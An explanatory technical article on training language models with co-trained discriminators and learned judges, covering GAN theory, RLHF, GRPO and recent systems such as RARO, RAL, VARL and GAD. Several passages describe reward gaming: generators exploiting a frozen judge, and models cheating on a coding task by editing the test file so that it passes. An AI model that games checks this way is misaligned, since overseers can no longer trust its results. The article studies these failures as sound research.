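# Generator-discriminator training loops and judges of quality fitted to one user

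## Generators, judges and the training step that connects them

A generator-discriminator training loop trains one AI model, the generator, with the help of a second, the discriminator. The generator produces answers, and the discriminator estimates whether an answer came from the generator or from a collection of good examples, usually made by people. Training alternates between teaching the generator to produce answers that pass for examples and teaching the discriminator to recognise the generator's latest answers. Developers use this method when they have examples of good answers but cannot write down what makes them good. A judge is any model that scores or compares answers, and a discriminator is one kind. Other judges learn from people's choices between answers, and a judge can also learn one person's standards.

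Grant abstracts show why a learned judge would be useful. A biomedical researcher can often tell a strong abstract from a weak one after a single reading. A simple program can count the words and look for a hypothesis, but it can't check whether the proposed experiments would test that hypothesis. Comparing a model's abstract with the one the applicant wrote doesn't help much either, because many abstracts could suit the same title. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) has a model write abstracts for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) from the title alone. One title promises a multi-antioxidant nanomedicine for acute kidney injury. The applicant proposed tiny particles of tellurium and caffeic acid, but another competent applicant might have proposed something else.

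Developers could write a rubric and have an existing language model apply it. Bou and colleagues object that writing a good rubric takes expertise, and that a generator trained directly against the resulting scores can exploit them. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) makes much the same criticism of hand-written rewards in general. Examples are easier to obtain than a good rubric. The NIH's public database supplied 45,718 titles with abstracts from a single fiscal year.

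### Learning from examples and learning from rewards

The generator here is a language model, which produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token and samples one at random. The same prompt can therefore yield different answers, and training by reward depends on that variety. Many recent models also write out reasoning before the final answer. In reinforcement learning, the generator is called the policy.

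The simplest way to use good examples is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make each token of an example answer more probable given the prompt and the tokens before it. SFT needs no judge, but *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) points to two weaknesses. First, the model always continues text from an example during fine-tuning, whereas in use it must continue its own text, including any mistakes. Second, an example answer does not come with the reasoning that led to it. To fit the answer properly, training would have to add up the probabilities of every chain of reasoning that might have produced it, and there are far too many chains to compute.

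How much this matters depends on the task. Bou and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on 20,000 multiplications of four-digit numbers, each with the right product, and it then solved 0.5% of new ones. The same model reached 93.8% when they trained it by reinforcement learning with an exact check of the answer. The comparison slightly favors reinforcement learning, because the fine-tuned model answered without any reasoning while the other could work the product out. Fine-tuning did better on a chemistry task, deriving a molecule's formula from a line of text that encodes its structure. It reached 94.5%, compared with 67.9% for reinforcement learning with an exact check.

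In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, each answer gets a numerical score (the reward), and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-reward answers more likely. This also makes the reasoning that preceded those answers more likely, so nobody has to supply the reasoning.

Left to itself, this process can carry the model a long way from where it began. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for drift, so that training maximises

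expected reward − β × KL(generator ‖ starting model).

KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is the average, over answers the generator now produces, of the logarithm of each answer's current probability divided by its probability under the starting model. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. The number β sets how heavily training penalizes this divergence. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), explains that the penalty is used because a learned reward is imperfect, and a generator that moves too far from the starting model may exploit the judge's weaknesses instead of improving.

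The penalised objective has an exact solution, in which the generator multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. With β = 0.05, if one answer's reward is 0.1 higher than another's, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of e², about 7.4. An answer with zero starting probability stays at zero, whatever its reward. Bou and colleagues used values of β between 0.005 and 0.05, but their update rescales the rewards first, so the factor is only a rough guide to their runs. The penalty doesn't depend on quality, so it restrains good changes as much as bad ones.

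### Where the reward comes from

A reward can come from a verifier, a rule or program that checks whether an answer is correct. For multiplication, the verifier returns 1 if the answer equals the product and 0 otherwise. Training on such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and it has produced much of the recent progress of language models in mathematics and programming. Verifiers are easy to run and consistent where they exist, but they can have gaps. In one of the tasks that Bou and colleagues used, the model completes a small Python file so that a test passes, and it may edit the test too. A verifier that runs the edited test would reward the model for rewriting it, so Bou and colleagues measured success with a separate check that ignored the submitted test. Even a sound verifier checks only correctness. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) argue in *Right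 in the Right Way* that this leaves much of an answer's quality unconstrained, so they add a discriminator trained on human examples.

Where no verifier exists, people can choose between answers. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) made this the standard method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They began with supervised fine-tuning, then had about 40 contractors rank four to nine answers to each prompt. Each ranking gives several preference pairs, which are two answers to the same prompt with a record of which one the person preferred. They used these pairs to train a reward model, a judge that scores each answer, and then trained the generator to raise that score. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

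A choice between two answers does not contain a number, so the reward model needs an assumption about how scores produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

P(a person chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in scores. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of two gives 0.88. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising −log P(chosen over rejected), averaged over the pairs. A pair the model ranks correctly by two points contributes a loss of 0.13, and a pair it ranks wrongly by two points contributes 2.13, so wrongly ranked pairs have more influence on training.

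Lambert (2025) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only differences between scores matter in this formula. Adding the same constant to every score changes no probability, so a score of 3 means only that people would probably choose that answer over one with a score of 1, not that the answer is good. The formula also assumes that everyone who makes choices shares one scale. The contractors whom Ouyang and colleagues hired agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Some of the remaining disagreement is carelessness, but some is surely taste, which a single scale averages away. Personal judges instead give scores that depend on which user an answer is for.

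A discriminator trains on the generator's own answers and on reference answers, which are examples that the generator should come to match. It doesn't need a rule or anybody's choices. Nobody has to label the answers by hand, because developers know where each one came from. In Bou and colleagues' version, the discriminator receives a prompt with one answer and outputs A for a reference answer or B for a generated one. The generator's reward is the probability that the discriminator assigns to A. This reward measures resemblance to the references, and how closely resemblance follows quality depends on the discriminator's adversarial training objective.

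### The group-based update

The training step uses the reward to change the generator's weights. Whether a reward of 0.4, for example, is good or bad depends on what the generator normally receives on the same prompt. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains an additional model to predict the expected reward, and this model is typically about as large as the generator. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) replaced PPO with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which needs no such model because it samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Cai and colleagues call GRPO the dominant algorithm for training with verifiable rewards, and most recent work with learned judges also uses it.

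For each answer in the group, GRPO computes an advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose the generator writes eight answers and the judge gives one a reward of 1 and the other seven 0. The mean is 1/8, or 0.125. The squared distances from the mean add up to 0.875. Dividing by seven and taking the square root gives a sample standard deviation of 0.354. The rewarded answer then has an advantage of 0.875/0.354, about 2.47, and each of the others has −0.125/0.354, about −0.35. Some implementations, such as the one in *expo* (2026), divide by eight instead of seven, which gives 2.65 and −0.38, a difference of no practical importance.

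Every token of an answer, including its reasoning, receives that answer's advantage. A positive advantage makes the tokens more likely, a negative one makes them less likely, and a zero advantage has no effect. GRPO also clips the update. Once a token's probability has moved by more than a set fraction (20% in the multiplication runs of Bou and colleagues), moving it further in the same direction no longer improves the objective. The KL penalty is a separate term.

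If all eight answers receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the generator learns nothing from that prompt, even if all eight were wrong (*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, 2026). A judge that gives graded scores can still separate eight wrong answers when some are less wrong than others. In the chemistry task, Bou and colleagues found usable differences in substantially more groups with a judge than with the exact check.

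But GRPO uses only an answer's score relative to the others in its group. Suppose a judge scores one answer 0.09 and the other seven 0.02. The advantages are again 2.47 and −0.35, the same as when a verifier finds one correct answer among eight. Dividing by the standard deviation makes a small difference in scores count as much as a large one, whether it reflects quality or noise. Cai and colleagues dropped the division for this kind of training because they found that it introduced bias. The advantage also depends on how many answers succeed. When four answers of eight earn a reward, each has an advantage of only 0.94, so a lone success is reinforced more than two and a half times as strongly. This helps if the lone success is a real discovery, but if the answer has merely exploited a flaw in the judge, it starts reward gaming, which raises the score without raising the quality.

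### The loop in outline

With a discriminator as the judge, one round of training runs as follows.

1. **Sample answers.** The generator writes a group of answers to each prompt in a batch. Bou and colleagues sampled eight per prompt in most of their runs and sixteen for the grant abstracts. *User context*, meaning what a system holds about one person, such as past choices, writing or conversations, can enter here as part of the prompt.
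2. **Judge them.** The judge scores each final answer without access to the reasoning. Answers in the wrong format receive zero. *User context* can enter as an extra input to the judge, so that the same answer earns different scores for different people.
3. **Update the generator.** GRPO turns the scores into advantages and changes the generator's weights, subject to the KL penalty.
4. **Update the judge.** The judge trains on the new answers, with the label "generated", and on reference answers to the same prompts, with the label "reference". *User context* can enter as training data, for instance when the references are one person's own writing. Then the next round begins.

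Training with a verifier, or with a judge whose weights stay fixed, uses only the first three steps. Reward models can also go through the fourth, with new preference pairs in place of reference answers. Ouyang and colleagues noted that they could keep collecting comparisons on their latest generator and train a new reward model on them, although most of their comparisons came from earlier fine-tuned models. Shao and colleagues tried periodically retraining the reward model on fresh answers mixed with 10% of older data. They also reset the starting model to the current generator each time, so the KL penalty measured drift only since the last reset. Co-training does the same thing much more often, with the judge and generator taking turns within a single run.

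The third step needs no change for a personal judge, because GRPO uses only the scores, regardless of whose standard produced them. But all the answers in a group must be for the same user. Otherwise, the group's average would mix several people's standards, and an answer could get a high advantage just because its user's judge tends to give high scores.

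## What a discriminator measures and what its reward teaches

The adversarial loop began with images. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, set a generator against a discriminator and likened them to counterfeiters and police, each improving until nobody can tell false notes from real ones. The pair is a generative adversarial network (GAN), and one formula scores both models:

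V = average of log D(y) over reference answers + average of log(1 − D(y)) over generated answers.

D(y) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that output y is a reference, and the logarithms are natural. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise V and the generator to lower it. A discriminator that is always certain and correct brings V to its maximum of 0. One that outputs 0.5 for everything gives a V of −log 4, or about −1.39.

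### The best possible discriminator

Take a single output y. Let p be its share of the reference answers and q its share of the generator's answers. It contributes p log D + q log(1 − D) to V. The slope of this expression in D is p/D − q/(1 − D), which is positive for small D, negative for large D, and zero where

D = p / (p + q).

So the best discriminator's score for an output depends only on how common that output is among the references relative to the generator's answers. The formula holds when the discriminator trains on equal numbers of each. With eight generated answers for every reference, it becomes p/(p + 8q), which lowers the scores but keeps their ranking.

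Suppose 80% of the references are concise and 20% are long, while the generator writes 40% concise and 60% long answers. The best discriminator gives a concise answer a score of 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4), or 0.67, and a long one 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6), or 0.25. Concise answers get a higher reward, so the generator shifts towards them.

If the discriminator stays fixed, the shift continues past 80%. A concise answer gets a reward of 0.67 where a long one would get 0.25, so the average reward keeps rising until the generator writes only concise answers. A KL penalty would slow this but wouldn't make it stop at the right point. At the penalised optimum, 99.96% of answers are concise with β = 0.05 and 61% with β = 0.5. A β near 0.23 happens to give 80%, but a developer would have to know the 80% target already to choose it.

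If the discriminator is retrained against a generator that is 100% concise, the best discriminator gives concise answers a score of 0.8/(0.8 + 1), or 0.44, and long ones 0.2/(0.2 + 0), or 1.0. Long answers score higher, so the generator moves back towards them, provided it still writes one occasionally, since reinforcement learning can reward only what the model samples. At 80% concise, both kinds score 0.5, so all the advantages are zero and training stops changing the generator. Retraining the discriminator therefore makes the generator match a distribution instead of maximising a score, as it would against a fixed discriminator.

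The same concise answer scored 0.67 in the first case and 0.44 in the second. D depends on more than the answer itself, so scores from different rounds of training are not comparable.

Goodfellow and colleagues also worked out what the generator minimises when the discriminator is always optimal. Substituting D = p/(p + q) into V gives −log 4 + 2 × JSD, where JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the average of the KL divergences from the references and from the generator to an equal mixture of the two. It is zero only when the distributions are identical. In the example, it starts at 0.086, falls to 0 when the generator matches the references, and rises to 0.075 when the generator is entirely concise, so overshooting leaves the generator hardly closer to the references than it was at the start.

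The proof that training makes the generator's distribution match the data's assumes that the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step, that both models have unlimited capacity, and that updates act directly on the generator's distribution. In practice, updates change the weights of a neural network, and Goodfellow acknowledges in his later *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) that the convergence results do not apply in that case because they depend on convexity. The 2014 paper already warned against training the generator for long without updating the discriminator, since the generator may then collapse onto a few outputs.

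A real discriminator also can't estimate p for each prompt, because a prompt usually comes with one reference answer, and one example isn't enough to determine a distribution. The discriminator has to pool evidence across prompts, so in practice it learns which of the properties it can detect are more common in references than in generated answers. *Right in the Right Way* makes the choice of properties explicit. Damani and colleagues pass each answer through a feature map, such as a summary of a story's plot, style and tone, and the discriminator compares only the results. The loop therefore matches the distribution of those features and no others. When they skipped the summary, the discriminator relied heavily on length.

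### Turning the probability into a reward

The generator is trained to maximise a reward, which can be computed from D in several ways. In the original objective, the generator minimises log(1 − D), but early in training, when the generator is poor and D is close to zero, this value barely changes as answers improve. If an answer's D rises from 0.001 to 0.01, log(1 − D) falls by only 0.009, while log D rises by 2.3. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore recommended maximising log D instead. The table gives the reward for the two kinds of answer in the example, before any retraining.

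| Reward | Concise (D = 0.67) | Long (D = 0.25) | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| log D | −0.41 | −1.39 | no limit | 0 |
| −log(1 − D) | 1.10 | 0.29 | 0 | no limit |
| √(D/(1 − D)) | 1.41 | 0.58 | 0 | no limit |
| logit, log(D/(1 − D)) | 0.69 | −1.10 | no limit | no limit |

These rewards all rise with D, so they rank answers identically and give every answer the same reward when the distributions match. They differ in how much weight they put on extremes, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation doesn't remove that difference. For example, in a group of eight answers, four might have a D of 0.6, three a D of 0.3 and one a D of 0.001. With D as the reward, their advantages are 0.84, −0.51 and −1.85, respectively. With log D, they are 0.49, 0.17 and −2.44, because the one terrible answer lowers the average so much that training reinforces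 the three mediocre ones.

Damani and colleagues give a more formal reason for preferring D itself. Their reward multiplies a verifier's result, 1 or 0, by g(D), where g is one of the transformations above. Their first proposition splits the expected reward into two factors:

expected reward = pass rate × A,

where A is the average of g(D). Strictly, the average must run over the answers that pass, because the others contribute nothing. Those are also the only generated answers on which they train the discriminator. Their second proposition says that, with the best possible discriminator, A measures how far the generator is from the references, and that the choice of g decides which measure of distance it is. The logit gives minus the KL divergence from the references. D gives

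A = 1/2 − Δ/4, where Δ is the sum over outputs of (p − q)²/(p + q).

Δ is the Vincze-Le Cam divergence. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for distributions that don't overlap, so A falls from 1/2 to 0 as Δ increases.

The sign of A matters because A is multiplied by the pass rate. Suppose the generator passes the verifier half the time, and 40% of its passing answers are concise. With D as the reward, A is 0.42 and the expected reward is 0.21. Passing every time would double the expected reward to 0.42, and matching the references without passing more often would raise it to 0.25. With the logit as the reward, A is −0.38, so passing every time would lower the expected reward from −0.19 to −0.38. This happens because a wrong answer earns 0, while a correct one that looks generated earns less than 0. Log D, which Damani and colleagues leave out of their comparison, has the same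 fault in a worse form because it is never positive.

They compare four transformations (the logit, −log(1 − D), the square root and D) and use D, the only one bounded on both sides, in all their experiments. Bounded rewards also keep a single odd answer from dominating an update. The second proposition is a little idealised, though. Training holds the discriminator fixed while the generator takes its step, so the step follows D, whereas the true slope of A is D². Since both increase with D, they favor the same answers and converge to the same match, but the generator doesn't descend the divergence in quite the way the proposition suggests.

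### The link to inverse reinforcement learning

Learning a reward from examples is older than GANs. Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), studied how to recover a reward function from behavior that is already optimal, the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning. The main difficulty is that many rewards explain the same behavior. A reward of zero for everything, for example, makes any behavior optimal, including the expert's. As a heuristic, Ng and Russell proposed choosing a reward that separates the observed behavior as sharply as possible from the alternatives. But Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note that even perfect information about optimal behavior does not identify the reward. Identifying it requires demonstrations by agents pursuing the same reward under different conditions, such as different weights on future rewards.

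A later version, maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, narrows the choice by assuming that the expert chooses each course of action with probability proportional to e^reward, so good actions are common and bad ones are exponentially rare. For single answers to a prompt, this makes the reward log p plus a constant. In the example, a concise answer gets a reward log 4, or 1.39, higher than a long one because people wrote four times as many concise answers. Inferring merit from frequency in this way is reasonable only when the people who wrote the references were trying to do well and mostly succeeded.

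Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, proved that learning a reward from an expert and then training a policy on it is equivalent to directly matching the policy's distribution over situations and actions to the expert's. There is therefore no need to recover the reward if the aim is only to act like the expert. A penalty on the reward function determines how the method measures the mismatch between the two distributions. With no penalty the match must be exact, which is useless with a finite sample because the policy could never do anything the sample does not contain. Ho and Ermon chose a penalty that turns the problem into the GAN objective, so the policy minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence, with an optional bonus for staying varied. Their discriminator labels the examples the other way round from Goodfellow's, which only reverses signs. For a language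 model, the situation is the prompt and the action can be the whole answer, so the policy matches the expert's distribution of answers.

"Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning" tested its method, GAIL, on nine simulated control tasks. On most of them, GAIL beat behavioral cloning, which is supervised imitation of each move and the equivalent of SFT. With a simulated humanoid, cloning never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance, while GAIL equalled the expert with every amount of data tested. Cloning needed fewer examples on a simple reaching task. GAIL also needed many practice runs, about as many as it takes to train an expert from the true reward.

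The connection became exact when Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, gave the discriminator a particular form. A language model can compute the probability q of its own output, so the discriminator needs to learn only the other half of the formula:

D = e^r / (e^r + q),

where r is the learned reward, with the constant that makes e^r sum to one already included. The logit of D is then r − log q. Averaged over the generator's answers, this is the expected reward plus the generator's entropy, a measure of how varied its answers are. Maximum entropy reinforcement learning maximises that same sum. Finn and colleagues showed that the discriminator's updates also coincide with those of an existing algorithm for inverse reinforcement learning.

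In this form, the best r is log p whatever the generator does, whereas the best ordinary discriminator changes with the generator. In the example, log p is −0.22 for a concise answer and −1.61 for a long one. If r were exact, a developer could freeze it and the generator would still settle at 80% concise, because the −log q term lowers the reward for whatever the generator overproduces. But computing q for a model that reasons before it answers requires the same impossible sum over chains of reasoning that hampers SFT.

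GAIL and the recent systems for language models use an unrestricted discriminator instead. As Finn and colleagues point out, the reward stays implicit in such a discriminator and nobody can extract it, so GAIL's users keep the policy and discard the discriminator. They lose little, because at the ideal end of training an unrestricted discriminator gives 0.5 to every sample from the references or the generator, good or bad, and would be worthless as a general grader.

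### Why the early text systems struggled

A GAN for images trains its generator by passing the discriminator's gradient back through the picture, which shows how to change each pixel to make the picture slightly more convincing. This doesn't work for text, because there is usually no word slightly different from "kidney" in the required direction. *SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) instead treated the generator as a policy, the next word as an action and the discriminator's score as the reward, which is essentially the arrangement still in use. The discriminator could judge only whole sentences, so *SeqGAN* scored each partial sentence by completing it several times and averaging the scores of the completions.

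SeqGAN and its successors reported gains over ordinary likelihood training, but *Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia et al., 2018) showed that the measures of success ignored variety. A model that only repeated one good sentence would have scored perfectly on some of them. Any language model can trade variety for quality by lowering its temperature, a setting that concentrates sampling on the most probable words. On SeqGAN's own synthetic test, where lower is better, SeqGAN scored 8.74 and a likelihood-trained model scored 9.40, but lowering the likelihood-trained model's temperature to 0.4 improved its score to 5.50. The paper then compared models across a range of temperatures and found likelihood training better at every level of variety, even though its own GAN had received six times as many tuning runs. *Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) narrowed the gap considerably, with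 results that depended on the metric.

Wu, Li and Yu (2020), in *TextGAIL*, blamed unreliable discriminators. They started both models from pretrained language models and had the discriminator compare a reference with a generated text instead of judging one text alone. They then tested the discriminator on choosing the sensible ending to a short story, a task it had not been trained for. It chose correctly 79.1% of the time, compared with 51.2%, about chance, without pretraining. A discriminator trained from scratch therefore apparently learns to detect generated text without learning much about whether the text makes sense. Human raters preferred TextGAIL's story endings to those of a likelihood-trained model by 60.5% to 23.4%, but their preferences did not differ significantly when the models wrote without a prompt. A good discriminator wasn't enough, though, because the run diverged when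 Wu and colleagues used pretrained models with SeqGAN's older training method.

### Resemblance, preference and correctness

A judge can measure whether an answer resembles the references, whether people prefer it, or whether it is correct. You can't tell from the mathematics which of these a given judge has learned to measure. TextGAIL's discriminator turns the scores of two texts into a probability with the same logistic formula as the Bradley-Terry model. The difference in scores gives an estimate of the odds of being chosen if the training labels record which text a person chose, or of the ratio of their p/q values if the labels record which text came from the references. Given one concise and one long answer from the example, the best discriminator trained on reference labels would put the probability that the concise one is the reference at 6/7, even though nobody had judged which answer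 is better.

The answers to the three questions often agree because people who write references usually try to be correct and to please their readers. The discriminator's success on story endings shows that text trained to resemble references can also make some sense. In bug fixing, however, Damani and colleagues found that a discriminator alone produced small, human-looking edits without making more programs work. The text shows how large an edit is, but checking whether it is correct may require running the program.

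The answers to these questions differ most clearly when the references share an error. If every reference gives the same wrong date for an event, p and the ideal D are both zero for an answer with the right date, so the correct answer earns the lowest possible reward. A reward model trained on people's choices would do better only if those people knew the date. A verifier with access to a reliable record would catch the error.

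The effect is less obvious when only some of the references contain an error. In one of Damani and colleagues' tasks, a model should solve an arithmetic puzzle but can cheat by editing the test, and 10% of the reference solutions cheat. Suppose the generator cheats 2% of the time. The best discriminator gives a cheating answer 0.1/(0.1 + 0.02), or 0.83, and an honest one 0.48, so its reward encourages cheating. If the generator cheats half the time, a cheating answer gets 0.17 and an honest one 0.64, so the reward discourages cheating. As with long answers, the reward pushes the generator to cheat as often as the references do. In practice, their generator ended near 1%, so a real loop need not stop at the rate the theory predicts. The verifier used in training could not detect the cheating because it ran the edited test.

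A similar problem arises when an answer is better than every reference. If no applicant has ever written so good a grant abstract, p is again zero. A trained discriminator may still score it highly at first, because it generalises from properties, such as clarity, that the abstract shares with the references. But once the generator regularly writes such abstracts, they are labelled as generated in retraining, and any property that distinguishes them from the references counts against them. Wu and colleagues suspected that this harms discriminators that see one text at a time, and when they switched to that kind, the generated texts shared fewer words and phrases with the references. That is weak evidence for their explanation, since overlap with the references can't show whether a text is better than they are. Comparing two texts doesn't solve the problem by itself, because the reference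 is still labelled the winner. People choosing between the two abstracts could pick the better one, so preference data is limited by what those people can recognise, not by the quality of the references. A verifier isn't limited by the references either, but it gives every correct answer a score of 1, whether the answer is brilliant or clumsy.

It is less clear which judge is right about a correct answer in an unusual style. Suppose a model repairs a faulty program by rewriting it from scratch, and the new version passes every test. The verifier gives it 1, but the discriminator gives it a low score because people usually fix a bug by changing a line or two. Damani and colleagues argue that the discriminator is right, because programmers want patches they can recognise. In mathematics, though, the discriminator might give the same low score to a valid proof by a new method, and so penalise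 the most valuable answer in the group. Multiplying the two scores reduces the conflict. A correct answer then earns its discriminator score, D, so one with a D of 0.05 still earns more than a wrong answer, but only a tenth of what a correct answer in the usual style would earn at 0.5.

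## Training on reference answers with a co-trained discriminator

A discriminator rewards answers for resembling the references, so experiments are needed to find out whether training on that reward also makes answers correct or useful. Four recent systems train language models on such a reward. Cai and colleagues built RARO (Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization), and Bou and colleagues built RAL (Reinforced Adversarial Learning). *Right in the Right Way* introduced VARL (Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning), and *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced GAD (Generative Adversarial Distillation).

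| System | References | What the judge receives | What it outputs | Generator's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RARO | Expert answers | An expert answer and a generated one | Which is the expert's, or a tie | 1 if the critic picks the generated answer, part of a point for a tie |
| GAD | A stronger model's answers | One answer | A score with no fixed range | The score |
| RAL | Human or checked model answers | One answer | Probability that it is a reference | The probability |
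| VARL | Human or model answers | Selected features of one answer | Probability that it is a reference | The probability if a verifier passes the answer, otherwise 0 |

Every judge also receives the prompt, and none of them sees the generator's reasoning.

### A critic that compares two answers

RARO trains one language model as both a generator and a critic. The generator reasons about a question and then answers it. The critic sees the question, an expert's answer and a generated answer, reasons about which answer is the expert's, and then picks one or declares a tie. The critic gets a reward of 1 for picking the expert's answer, and the generator gets 1 if the critic picks the generated answer. In a tie, each gets a reward between 0.5 and 0.6. RARO trains both roles with reinforcement learning (GRPO) because there are no examples of the reasoning that should lead to a verdict.

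Cai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on three tasks. In Countdown, the model must combine four numbers to make 24, and GPT-5 wrote the expert answers. DeepMath is a collection of about 103,000 mathematics problems with known answers. For poetry, the references were human poems, and GPT-5 wrote a prompt to fit each one. The table gives accuracy in percent for Countdown and DeepMath. For poetry, it gives the share of comparisons in which GPT-5 preferred the generated poem to the human one.

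| Task and model size | Before training | SFT | RARO | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion parameters | 2.0 | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| DeepMath, 1.5 billion | 29.6 | 35.7 | 41.3 | 50.9 |
| DeepMath, 3 billion | 39.4 | 39.0 | 49.1 | 55.8 |
| DeepMath, 7 billion | 44.2 | 42.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| Poetry, 7 billion | 1.2 | 5.9 | 25.0 | none exists |

On Countdown, RARO achieved 94% of the improvement that a verifier produced, although it needed more training steps. On DeepMath, it achieved only 55% to 60%, depending on model size. RARO probably did worse there because checking a mathematics answer often means solving the problem, whereas anyone can check a Countdown answer with a little arithmetic. When the two answers differ, a verifier can look up the right one, but the critic has to work it out using the same model that struggled with the problem as the generator. RARO still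 beat every other method that didn't use a verifier. The best of those on DeepMath, which rewarded the model's reasoning for making the expert's answer more probable, reached 49.3% with the largest model.

The generator learned to search. The fine-tuned model's accuracy on Countdown stayed at 40.7% regardless of how many tokens it could use, while RARO's rose from 33.1% with 256 tokens to 61.3% with 4,096. In one example, the model tries nineteen wrong combinations of 19, 11, 48 and 6, some of them more than once, before it finds 48/(19 − (11 + 6)). Its output also describes 36 and 50 as "too low", although the target is 24. Training never penalises such errors directly because the critic judges only the final answer.

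The critic remained useful after training. Cai and colleagues had the largest DeepMath model write 16 answers to each problem and used the critic to run a knockout tournament between them, which raised accuracy from 57.8% to 68.4%. If training had ended ideally, the critic would have been unable to tell the generator's answers from the experts', so the tournament's success also suggests that the generator was still some way from matching them.

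The poetry result is harder to interpret because GPT-5 was the only judge, and it still preferred the human poem three times out of four. The 25% win rate is more than four times what fine-tuning achieved, though, and it grew steadily with model size.

### References from a stronger model

GAD applies the same idea to distillation, in which a small model, the student, is trained to imitate a larger one, the teacher. The teacher was GPT-5-Chat, whose developer sells access to its text but not its internal probabilities. Chi and colleagues collected its answers to 200,000 chat prompts and trained five students with between 3 and 14 billion parameters. The discriminator starts as a copy of the student, with an extra output that scores each answer. It trains on pairs of answers with the Bradley-Terry loss, always treating the teacher's answer as the preferred one.

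GPT-4o then scored the students on a scale where 50 means an answer as good as GPT-4o's own. On new chat prompts, GAD raised the largest student's score from 50.0 to 52.1, while fine-tuning on the same answers raised it to 50.6. The teacher scored 51.7. On each of three other sets of prompts, GAD improved this student and fine-tuning did not. In almost every comparison, human evaluators preferred GAD's answers more than half the time and the alternative's less than 30% of the time.

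Length may account for some of the gain. On the chat prompts, the largest student averaged 439 tokens per answer, compared with 329 for the teacher and 322 for the original model, although Chi and colleagues write that GAD keeps the original model's length. They also chose the checkpoint with the best GPT-4o score among those with acceptable lengths, which would favor longer answers if GPT-4o does. A student that had matched its teacher's distribution would also have matched the length of its answers, and length is about the easiest difference for a discriminator to learn.

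But GAD's student learned more than the teacher's phrasing. The fine-tuned student shared more short word sequences with the teacher than GAD's student did, yet it scored lower.

Chi and colleagues also tested whether the discriminator needs to keep learning. They trained one on the answers of a fine-tuned student, froze it, and used it to train that student further. After about 300 steps, the student was exploiting the frozen discriminator with answers of up to 1,300 tokens. Training remained stable when the discriminator continued to learn.

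But the discriminator may be unnecessary for this kind of imitation. In *SODA*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded each student's answers once, before any training, and paired them with the teacher's. They then used direct preference optimization (DPO) to raise the probability of the teacher's answers relative to the student's, without a separate judge. Their method matched or beat GAD in 15 of 16 combinations of model and test set, and training was ten times faster.

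This does not seem to carry over to tasks that need reasoning. Cai and colleagues tried three rounds of DPO with fresh pairs, and the 7-billion-parameter model never exceeded 36.9% on DeepMath, compared with 44.2% before training. A chat answer contains nearly everything a model needs to imitate, but an expert's final answer to a mathematics problem leaves out the reasoning that produced it. DPO on such final answers probably teaches the model to answer without reasoning first.

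### A larger judge that sees one answer

RAL keeps the judge and the generator separate, so the judge can be much larger than the generator. Both come from the Qwen3 family. The judge classifies each answer in a single token, without reasoning. Its training uses the ordinary classification loss, which penalises it for giving a low probability to the answer's true source. Bou and colleagues first tested RAL on three tasks with a verifier, which they used only to measure the results, not to train RAL. One task was Countdown-Code (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), the arithmetic puzzle with an editable test file.

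| Task and generator size | Verifier | Judge × verifier | SFT | RAL, judge of equal size | RAL, largest judge reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication, 0.6 billion | 0.938 | 0.925 | 0.005 | 0.861 | 0.949 (4 billion) |
| Countdown-Code, 1.7 billion | 0.858 | 0.854 | 0.449 | 0.718 | 0.878 (32 billion) |
| Chemical formulas, 8 billion | 0.679 | 0.776 | 0.945 | 0.773 | 0.816 (32 billion) |

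The figures for multiplication and formulas are accuracies, but those for Countdown-Code are average rewards. A well-formed answer that failed still received a reward of 0.2, so an average of 0.878 may mean that the model solved only about 85% of the puzzles.

With a large judge, RAL did about as well as the verifier on multiplication and Countdown-Code. Its scores in the table are slightly higher, but the margins of error overlap, and Bou and colleagues trained RAL for longer than the verifier runs. On formulas, RAL clearly beat the verifier. The graded scores probably helped there, because the generator started with low accuracy, which left more groups without a correct answer.

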